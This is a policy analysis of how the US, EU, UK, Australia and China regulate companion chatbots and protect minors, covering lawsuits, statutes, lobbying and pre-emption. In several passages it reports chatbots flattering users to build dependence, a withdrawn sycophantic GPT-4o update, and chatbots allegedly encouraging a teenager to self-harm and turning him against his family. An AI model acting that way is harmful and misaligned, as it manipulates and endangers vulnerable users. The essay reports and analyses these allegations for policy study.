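The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. This is hard to treat as deception, because a flattering reply is not a claim about the product. It may fit better under the rule against unfair practices, which many states also have. Under the FTC's version, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh, so this approach again requires proof of injury.

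OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode could help either side, because the company had rewarded replies that users liked but soon withdrew the update. Internal records showing that it kept the flattery so that people would stay online would be much stronger evidence that it planned to make users dependent.

The complaints also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without doing enough to find out which users were children. Federal law requires parental consent for data from children under 13 if a service is aimed at them or the company knows their age. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is for a general audience and that its rules exclude children under 13, but that defence weakens as its age-prediction software improves.

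The complaints also cover matters well beyond companionship, such as bad tax advice and AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. This breadth may give the states more bargaining power, but it could also distract a jury from the children at the centre of the case. The October suits are less than eight weeks old, so most of these arguments are still to come.

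### Fines and court-ordered changes

Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a landmark August 2026 settlement with Meta over teenagers and social media may have encouraged the states to pursue OpenAI. Authorities in such cases can seek money, changes to the product, or both.

A fine changes a company's behaviour only if it makes the behaviour unprofitable. Suppose a flattering chatbot brings in an extra $200 million a year, a case takes four years, and the state has a 25% chance of winning. The company would earn $800 million before judgment, so the fine would have to exceed $3.2 billion to make the flattery unprofitable. Under SB 1119, a fine that large would require about 640,000 affected children, assuming one negligent violation per child at the maximum penalty of $5,000.

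Companies may be able to afford even very large fines. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, about 7% of its revenue that year, for allegedly breaking the 2012 settlement.

A court order can end a practice no matter how profitable it is. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to a $275 million penalty over children's privacy and to an order that required it to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. The order protected young players immediately, even if their parents had never heard of the case. Under SB 1119, the attorney general and children who suffer actual harm can seek such orders, but local prosecutors cannot.

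In a 2022 settlement, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data it had allegedly collected illegally from children, along with any algorithms built from the data. A similar order against a chatbot company could force it to retrain a model, which might cost more than the fine. Courts may hesitate to issue such an order if children's conversations were a tiny part of the training data.

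An order against a chatbot company has to be specific enough for a court to enforce. An order to "stop being sycophantic" would lead to years of argument. A court could more easily order the company to alert a parent with a linked account after repeated signs of suicidal intent, or to limit how often the chatbot's verdicts follow a pupil's opinion to a set rate.

Companies replace their models several times a year, so a court order about one model's faults could soon be out of date. The order would work better if it applied to every later version and gave an independent monitor access to the model and a sample of its conversations. The company would pay for the monitor, but the court should choose the monitor.

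## Remedies outside the United States

US states wrote new statutes for chatbots. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have mostly extended laws written for product safety, personal data, social media and pornography, while China has issued rules specifically for humanlike AI. These different approaches largely determine which harms each regime covers.

### The European Union's notice and its ban on manipulation

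Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The notice must appear by the first interaction. The act does not require reminders, unlike the US states that require one every hour for minors. It also requires no notice where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, so a companion app advertised as "your AI friend" may not need one. The European Commission has published guidelines on these duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the Baltic law firm COBALT.

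The act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, could do more. Companies may not use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's ability to make informed decisions, or exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or hardship. The ban applies only if the conduct distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator does not have to prove that the company intended this effect, although companies could cite the word "purposefully" to dispute that. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

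The harm requirement is the main obstacle. Some companion apps make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and in Julian De Freitas's experiments several such tactics kept people sending messages. That is arguably manipulation, but a few extra messages are not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that months of these replies were likely to injure someone, which the research doesn't yet establish. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban mention humanlike systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children, so the Commission evidently thinks companion apps can break the law.

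The EU amended the act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments did not postpone the chatbot notice, as Slovenia's communications regulator confirms in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The remaining dates are:

- **2 December 2026:** new bans begin on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
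- **9 December 2026:** the revised Product Liability Directive starts to apply.
- **2 December 2027:** the postponed duties begin for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** similar duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Ordinary companion chatbots mostly fall outside both sets of duties.

The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help in regulating a company like OpenAI, which runs its chatbot on its own models and would otherwise answer to a different authority in each country.

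### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The revised directive defines software as a product, while US courts are still deciding whether it is one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so someone with diagnosed depression could claim without a physical injury.

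Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. This would help a claimant who has revealing chat logs but cannot explain how the model works. A small statistical increase in risk would not be enough evidence on its own.

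The directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. A company could argue that its chatbot's replies are information too. The claimant would answer that the replies result from the software's design, much as Judge Conway reasoned in *Garcia*. The directive depends on national legislation, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules.

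Proposals on minimum ages and addictive design are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. It also called for a ban on the most harmful addictive features. The Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design, but it is not yet law.

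### Italy's action against Replika

Europe's best-known case against a companion app relied on data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the US company Luka to stop processing the data of Italian users of its app, Replika. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It had no age check and did not block users who said they were minors.

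The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing people's data when the first order was made, and that its age checks were still inadequate.

The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had hurt anyone, so it could act years before researchers had measured the effects of companion chatbots. But data protection law only indirectly controls what a chatbot tells people. A company with clear privacy notices and a good age check could still make its adult users dependent on its chatbot.

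### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, one of the kinds of service that Parliament had in mind. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the UK's communications regulator, lists three of them:

- services where users share content with one another
- services that search more than one website or database
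- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio.

A service like Character.AI should qualify because its users publish characters for others to talk to, and ChatGPT should qualify because it can search the web. A private companion chatbot that does neither is outside the act unless it can generate pornography. This third category does not explicitly include text, so an app that only writes sexual role-play may also be outside the act.

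*Growing up in the online world* (2026), a policy paper from the government's technology department, DSIT, says the act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. CREATe, a UK research centre, objects that calling the remaining gap a "loophole" understates the problem, because the act's definitions leave out what a chatbot mainly does. Both can be right, since the act may cover a popular chatbot because of an added search function. A company that removed the function could then leave the act's scope without making its product any safer.

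The gap has already hampered Ofcom. Early in 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the separate Grok app in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by the UK's digital and culture department (DCMS).

### How the UK government plans to close the gap

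The UK Parliament enacted two relevant laws on 29 April 2026, both summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The laws mostly give ministers powers to make rules for chatbots later.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to any internet service that can generate content with AI. The extended duties could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK. They would not cover one that flatters a teenager or discourages them from seeing friends, because neither is illegal.

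On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use this power. It closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS promises regulations later that year. Companies that broke the new duties could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million maximum would apply to any company with qualifying revenue below £180 million, so it could bankrupt a start-up.

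The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers power to keep children away from particular services or features, whether or not the content is illegal. DSIT plans to use powers of this kind to:

- bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content
- stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play
- require chatbots to impose regular breaks on under-18s.

The department has not decided how long or how frequent the breaks should be, and will ask an expert panel. This is more careful than copying a three-hour interval from another statute, although the panel will find little research on chatbots. The government also says it may ban children from some chatbots that give harmful mental-health advice if other measures fail. It has promised the further regulations by July 2027.

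More than 116,000 people responded to the consultation behind these plans. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who took part, 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not represent the whole country.

DSIT also cites an Ofcom experiment on a mock social network, in which 95% of participants left the protective default settings on. Teenagers may try harder to change the settings on an app they care about.

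Separate regulations, now before Parliament, would bar under-16s from major social networks starting on 26 May 2027. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) lists X among them. A 15-year-old would presumably lose access to Grok on X, but the ban would not obviously stop them from using the separate Grok app.

### Australia's codes and the risks they leave out

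Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes. Companies draft a code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers it if it provides adequate safeguards. Registration makes the code enforceable. In September 2025 the commissioner registered six codes covering products that include app stores, games, AI services and companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. The codes took effect in March 2026.

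According to eSafety, a companion chatbot must provide crisis and mental-health information. It must also either be unable to generate sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or use appropriate age assurance to keep children from accessing it. An operator can therefore keep its teenage users without checking ages if it makes the chatbot safe enough for everyone. For operators that prefer to check, Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* lists identity documents, credit cards and AI-based recognition as options. Face estimation is least reliable for people near the age limit.

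The codes define risk by the material a child might see. eSafety names sexual conversations and the encouragement of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating as dangers. These are easier to test for than dependence, and they include the worst harms alleged in the US lawsuits. But a chatbot could apparently comply with the codes while encouraging dependence, for example by telling a child every evening that nobody else understands them.

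Enforcement against AI companion companies has so far mainly meant requiring them to answer questions. On 16 October 2025, the eSafety commissioner sent legal notices to four providers, including Character Technologies and Chai Research, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. eSafety said a company that ignored its notice risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

The commissioner published the findings in March 2026. Most of the services had relied on users to declare their own age, and many lacked effective protection against sexually explicit content, according to the summary in CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. Self-declaration is a weak barrier. In a UK survey by the charity Internet Matters, which DSIT cites, 13% of children aged 9 to 16 admitted entering a false birth date to get past an age check.

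Some of the four improved their age checks after receiving the notices. Character.AI reported that it had introduced or planned age assurance, limits on open-ended chat and software to detect users' mood, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*. The notices may have helped, but Character.AI was also facing US lawsuits and restricted minors worldwide that autumn.

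The companies' answers predate the chatbot codes, so they cannot show whether the codes work. A company that defies a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the regulator will take enforcement action over systemic non-compliance, so a single bad conversation will probably not lead to a penalty. New York's law, by contrast, arguably lets the state seek $25,000 for each such conversation.

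### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's rules are final and in force, despite the word "interim" in their title. Five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures took effect on 15 July and make providers liable for violations.

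A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator before it launches a humanlike service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Character.AI's reported 160,000 monthly users in Australia alone would exceed the monthly threshold. California will also require an assessment before release, but operators there will not have to share it.

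The regulators' draft of December 2025 shows how they approached dependence and emergencies. Its details may differ from the adopted text:

- **Dependence:** providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or get them addicted. They had to watch for signs of dependence and intervene.
- **Time:** after two hours of continuous use, the chatbot had to prompt the user to pause.
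- **Minors:** emotional companionship required a guardian's explicit consent. Guardians could block characters, limit time and see a summary of the child's use.
- **Human intervention:** if a user explicitly stated an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, a member of staff had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The adopted version appears to be stricter on minors and to bar virtual partners and relatives for them altogether.

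Like Washington's rule on praise, the draft's rule on addiction had the weakness of depending on what the company intended. Chinese regulators can investigate intent more easily because they receive a safety assessment before launch.

Human takeover is the most ambitious duty in any of these regimes. A trained person can ask questions, notice a joke and remember their safety training throughout a long conversation. But takeovers would require a lot of staff. The hypothetical service used earlier to illustrate crisis alerts had a million teenage users and about 11,000 flagged conversations a week. Limiting takeovers to explicit statements, as the draft did, would reduce the number of conversations staff had to handle.

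These protections come with a good deal of state control. The draft also banned content that harms national security or "national honour". The adopted measures require user identification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. A teenager who wants to talk about sexuality or politics may reasonably fear both the company and the government. Another country could copy the two-hour prompt or the human takeover without the censorship, but it would still need a way to reach a user's family.

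### A 15-year-old with a companion app

Suppose a 15-year-old signs up, giving their real age, to an app that offers a virtual partner. The app is text-only, does not search the web and does not let users share characters. The teenager chats with it from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. one evening in mid-December 2026, says at 9.30 p.m. that they intend to kill themselves, and later needs hospital treatment. The comparison below leaves out general criminal law.

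| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A legal basis for using the child's data; no general age check | One notice, unless it is obvious that the partner is AI; no manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Possible fines; a product liability claim if the app is new enough |
| UK | Data protection duties, but none under the Online Safety Act | No required break or crisis message yet | No Online Safety Act case; perhaps a negligence claim |
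| Australia | Age assurance, or a chatbot that cannot produce the restricted material | Crisis and mental-health information | Possible action by eSafety; the codes themselves provide no compensation |
| China | A safety assessment and user identification; apparently no virtual partners for minors | In the draft, a prompt to pause at 9 p.m. and a human takeover at 9.30 p.m. | In the draft, contact with a guardian; penalties for the provider |

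EU law provides the least help when the teenager messages the chatbot at 9.30 p.m., relative to what it offers afterwards. The AI Act does not specifically require a crisis protocol, but a company that may have to pay for a psychiatric injury has a financial reason to build one. In Australia, the teenager would receive crisis information that night, though nobody would have to alert a parent. China's draft rules would have brought in another person if the software detected the message and the contact details were correct.

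If the teenager had claimed to be 19, Australia's age-assurance duty would matter most, because under it a typed birth date should not be enough to unlock explicit material. China's identification rule might also reveal the false age, unless the teenager used a relative's details.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act would apply to the service if the company added a gallery where users could publish their own characters, even if the teenager never used it. The company would then have to assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful content in the gallery. It would still be debatable whether those duties covered the teenager's private conversation with the company's own character.

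## How the problem is framed, and who gets to write the rules

Italy acted against Replika over personal data, while Australia's codes mainly cover the material a chatbot might show a child. Each approach follows from a view of what is wrong with chatbots. At least five such views compete in the United States, and they differ on whether the company, the parent or the user has to change.

People can describe the Texas case that Senator Kim's office cited in very different ways. According to America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, the parents of an autistic teenager known as J.F. had banned social media at home and used Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so J.F. could download it at 15 without their knowledge. He stopped talking and lost twenty pounds, and his parents checked his phone without finding the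 cause. His mother alleges in a lawsuit that the app's characters encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family.

Someone who sees chatbots as defective products would ask why the design allowed those replies. Someone worried about deception would ask about the 12+ rating, and a public-health specialist would ask why nobody had to test the app before children used it. A defender of parental authority would ask why two careful parents could not find out what their son was doing. A critic of moral panics would ask whether lawmakers should base the rules for millions of people who come to no harm on a terrible case.

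### A defective product

Lawyers for injured families take this view, as do the senators behind the AI LEAD Act. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) turned it into model legislation, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for two consumer and privacy groups and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that the model bill would classify chatbots as products, set liability standards and let a state's attorney general write safety rules. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it, and two House Democrats introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in Congress in July 2026.

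The company chooses a chatbot's training, memory and safeguards, and users cannot inspect any of them. Liability makes the company pay for injuries that families would otherwise bear, without requiring legislators to predict every dangerous feature.

Unlike a kettle, which does the same thing for everyone, a chatbot gives replies that depend on what the user writes, and those replies may count as speech. A company that fears a jury verdict may block helpful answers along with harmful ones. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that some liability proposals are likely to create new problems.

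The bill reaches further than Ben Winters suggested when he told Bloomberg Government that companies have nothing to worry about if they don't sell people's data or use it for targeted advertising. A chatbot with no advertising can still encourage a user to self-harm, and product liability exists for such injuries.

### A deceptive business practice

The attorneys general suing OpenAI mostly take this view, and they seek penalties and court orders. The view fits part of J.F.'s case very well, because a misleading age rating defeated a control his parents had set. A state can usually win without proving that the chatbot injured anyone.

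The weakness of treating these harms as deception is that a company can end the deception by disclosing the truth. An app with an accurate age rating and a plain warning that its characters flatter people might no longer mislead anybody, but a lonely 17-year-old could still come to depend on it.

### A public-health hazard

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares companion chatbots with medicines. US regulators require laboratory, animal and human tests that take about nine years before a drug reaches patients, while chatbots reach the public with almost no checks. The essay argues that treating companions as a health issue would justify banning minors from using them and removing addictive features.

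This approach can deal with harms that courts miss. If a chatbot slightly raises every teenager's risk of injury, no family can prove from the statistics that the chatbot injured their child, but a health regulator could act without knowing which users it had hurt.

Medicine also has strict standards of evidence, which the essay doesn't always meet. It states as fact that a chatbot convinced a boy to kill himself, but this was an allegation in a case that settled. It also states as fact that some chatbots induce psychosis, which researchers have not established. Nine years of testing would make little sense for software that companies replace several times a year.

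Ambrose objects to comparing chatbots with alcohol and tobacco because those products harm children whatever the brand, whereas chatbots differ from one another. That is a good argument against banning all companion chatbots, but it also supports testing each one, as drug regulators do with medicines.

### A threat to parental authority

The America First Policy Institute wants companies to link every minor's account to a parent's by default. Parents could choose between weekly summaries and immediate alerts, and type in their own limits on what the chatbot may discuss. If a child died, the family could obtain the conversations without suing. Senator Cruz made a similar case for the CHATBOT Act, saying it would put parents in charge.

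Families differ, and under this approach the state does not have to decide what a 15-year-old may talk about. J.F.'s parents did nearly everything a careful parent could do and still lacked the information they needed.

The approach does much less for a child whose parents are inattentive or abusive, and nothing for an adult like Jonathan Gavalas. It could also let a company blame parents who never set the controls. The institute also wants alerts for words such as "anxiety", "depression" and "sex", which would flag a pupil revising biology. Parents who receive several false alarms a week will probably stop reading them.

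The institute's proposal on disclosure is stronger. Every quarter, companies would have to publish the risks they have found for minors, how often those risks materialise, and how often their safeguards fail to catch them. Researchers lack these figures, and people who reject parental monitoring could still support publishing them.

### A moral panic

Ambrose argues that legislators reflexively try to "protect the children" from every new technology, and that talk of chatbot addiction repeats old fears about television, video games and social media. This view leads to mostly light remedies: a voluntary child flag, parental controls, lessons in digital literacy, more research and industry standards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes several of the same bills, but it argues more from privacy and free expression than from the claim that people are overreacting.

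Ambrose acknowledges the deaths and writes that recent tragedies show a clear need for effective regulation, but objects to rushed laws whose harms are easy to overlook. A teenager who asks about sexuality may be refused an answer, and an adult may stop using a chatbot rather than show it a passport, but such cases get little public attention. Legislators have also acted on weak evidence before, as California did with violent video games.

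Past false alarms are weak evidence that this one is false, because a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer a suicidal user. Some of the most worrying evidence also comes from the companies, which have no reason to start a panic. OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered people and admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Meta's staff approved rules that let chatbots flirt with children.

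### What each view makes of sycophancy

| View | What sycophancy is | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | A flaw that training produced | The companies that built and sold the chatbot |
| Deceptive practice | Manipulation, or a danger the company hid | The company |
| Public-health hazard | An addictive feature | The company, with the state deciding what reaches the market |
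| Parental authority | One of the risks that parents cannot see | The company for tools and information, then the parent |
| Moral panic | A style that many users prefer | The user or parent, through settings |

The research fits the first description best, since training can produce flattery that nobody asked for. Brookings goes further and writes that companies program chatbots to be sycophantic to keep people online. That may be true of some companies, but the GPT-4o episode does not prove it.

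A training flaw can still become manipulation if a company discovers that its chatbot flatters people, sees that they return more often, and chooses to leave the flattery in place for that reason. Users do prefer flattery, though partly because they mistake it for objectivity.

How a law defines sycophancy depends on which description its drafters accept. A text reproduced by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". This definition adopts the manipulation view, although the words "or effect" mean that a prosecutor would not have to prove the company's intent. It would not cover a chatbot that endorsed a delusion without keeping the user online longer. A definition based on the training flaw would cover any answer that shifts to match the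 user's opinion, whether or not the company gains from it.

### Google's part in the state bills

NPR's September 2026 investigation into how Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country reported that some of the year's new laws will exempt most of the popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, which appeared in March, explains how such exemptions work. The AI news site compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with one that Oregon had just passed. They had nearly the same structure but differed in three ways:

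- **Coverage:** all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could release companies like Meta and Google from the duties.
- **Enforcement:** they limited injured users' ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- **Knowledge of age:** Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's protected only minors with an account, so a child using a free chatbot without registering got nothing.

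Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in writing them.

Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, gave the explanation. He had not seen a model bill and said that Google discussed individual provisions with lawmakers and was consistent about what it wanted. The group also argued that even Hawaii's wording might force companies to check ages or collect too much data, because verifying that a user is a minor requires invading privacy.

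The privacy argument is a reasonable defence of a narrow rule on knowledge, but it does not justify exempting chatbots inside other services, because a chatbot in a social media app can harm a child just as much as one with its own app.

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that lobbyists supply entire bills and then use proxy groups to make the bills appear to have local support. Similar wording in six states suggests coordination but doesn't show who wrote it.

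Model bills are also common on the other side. The groups behind the People-First bill were talking to lawmakers in eight more states, according to Bloomberg Government. But their bill lists its authors at the front, so legislators can see whose interests it might serve. States could require the same openness of all sponsors by making them disclose any outside draft they used.

Lobbying did not always determine the final text. By the summer, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska had enacted companion-chatbot laws, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Colorado's senators had also proposed narrowing the exemption for features inside other software. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) complained that large technology companies had "killed or gutted" bills in state after state, but it praised New York's bill, which legislators developed with the attorney general and passed unanimously.

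### Why a company might back a strict law

A company may support one bill because it fears another. According to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025), technology groups in 2025 preferred California's SB 243 to the more sweeping AB 1064, even though SB 243 lets injured people sue. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

OpenAI's position in California changed during 2026. It had proposed a ballot measure on children and AI that competed with one from Common Sense Media. In January the two merged their proposals into one measure, which they presented as strong protection for children. It included age assurance, parental controls and independent audits. OpenAI later supported SB 1119, which contains all three.

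Whether rules are passed by ballot measure or by bill affects who controls them afterwards. Legislators can amend SB 1119 whenever they like, but California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have approved unless the measure allows it. Whoever writes a successful measure can therefore fix its wording for years, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months.

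OpenAI may sincerely believe in SB 1119, and it also has commercial reasons to accept it. It had already built age prediction and parental controls, so compliance will cost it less than it will cost a rival that has to build them. But the law also limits this advantage by exempting smaller competitors from audits until 2032, and it lets children who suffer actual harm sue OpenAI.

The same company has also worked against state regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Chamber of Progress said that lawmakers should invite innovation instead of driving it away. The company's positions are compatible, since it can want a single light national law and, failing that, a state law it has helped to shape.

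### The executive order of December 2025

The national law that these companies want would override state laws, which is called pre-emption. Its supporters have a fair point, because states already disagree about how often chatbots must give reminders, what an operator must know about a user's age and how long a chatbot may store a child's secrets. A start-up with five employees has to follow all of these rules if it has users in every state.

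President Trump signed an order on the subject on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, works indirectly:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states that have them can lose some federal broadband money.
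- The FTC must explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules that make AI alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws but leaves "child safety protections" alone.

The child-safety exception appears only in the last of these instructions, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law that protects children. The argument about truthful outputs should not defeat rules against flattery, since those rules push chatbots towards accuracy. Requirements for notices and annual reports are more open to challenge, because the Commerce Department must also list laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

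So far the Trump administration has mostly left state chatbot laws alone, and it let states go ahead with rules on companion chatbots. By contrast, MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee lawmakers gutted a bill on advanced AI models after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri liability bill met resistance because the state might lose $900 million in broadband funding.

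That tolerance may not last, because the White House has since described the exception more narrowly. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, it asks Congress to spare "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A statute written only for chatbots, like SB 243, does not obviously qualify. The White House also recommends federal rules on age assurance and on features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation, but it warns Congress against "open-ended liability".

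Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration offered Congress a trade in June. Congress would block state AI laws and in return pass federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people. The talks were difficult. Child-safety groups disliked giving up state laws, and factions in the White House disagreed about how many to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

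### The KIDS Act

The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026). The package includes the SAFE BOTs Act. The version advanced by a House committee would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and advise children to take a break after three hours, and would bar them from posing as licensed professionals (Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*). According to Ambrose, the KIDS Act also requires crisis referrals.

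The duties resemble those in California's SB 243 but apply to more children. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that they cover users whom a company "should have known" were minors, whereas SB 243 requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the duties. Courts are fairly lenient towards laws that make a business state plain facts about its product, so the notice that a chatbot is not human should be among the parts more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

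Members of Congress disagree about how the act would affect state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell said that its wording would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California. Representative Frank Pallone replied that the drafters wrote it to let states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)).

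The Congressional Research Service's reading of the act supports Pallone. The act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and it expressly preserves product liability claims and state laws that give minors greater protection. Washington's hourly reminders and California's two-hour daily limit should therefore survive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called the provision "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Companies could still argue that a strict state rule obstructs Congress's purpose, but the act's text offers little support for that argument.

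The Senate's other objection is that the House removed the duty of care from KOSA. The Senate version would require platforms to use reasonable care when designing features. The House version requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address certain harms. A platform with sensible written procedures might comply with the House version even if a feature kept hurting children. The Record reported that Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn called the result "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability".

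This argument matters less for chatbots than for social media. Senator Cruz described KOSA to the Senate Commerce Committee as covering online platforms including social media, video games, messaging and streaming, so a Senate victory might do little about a standalone companion app.

### The three-year freeze

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a different proposal on 4 June, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo audits, mostly about catastrophic risks. Obernolte said the draft would promote innovation and protect Americans from emerging risks.

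The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the proposal would preserve product liability claims and state laws on how companies deploy and offer AI. The state laws it says would be overridden concern training data and the labelling of AI-generated media. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that laws on companion chatbots would not be affected.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) disagrees in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). It argues that a rule against encouraging self-harm is a rule about development, because a company can comply only by training the model differently.

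Rules on chatbots' behaviour don't necessarily regulate how models are trained, because a company can add filters, end sessions, check ages and change a chatbot's standing instructions after training. OpenAI used such instructions to limit GPT-4o's flattery within hours. But sycophancy is hard to remove without more training, so a company sued under New York's flattery ban could argue that the state was really regulating how it trains models. The better answer is that New York regulates what companies offer to minors, however they achieve it. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that preserves rules on chatbots' behaviour towards users.

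The broader objection, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call, is that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft contains few protections for chatbot users, so if it displaced a state chatbot law, it would leave a gap in protection.

### The Senate draft and its duty of care

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill with a duty of care for AI developers. Chatbot bills use the same phrase, but this duty concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*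 (2026).

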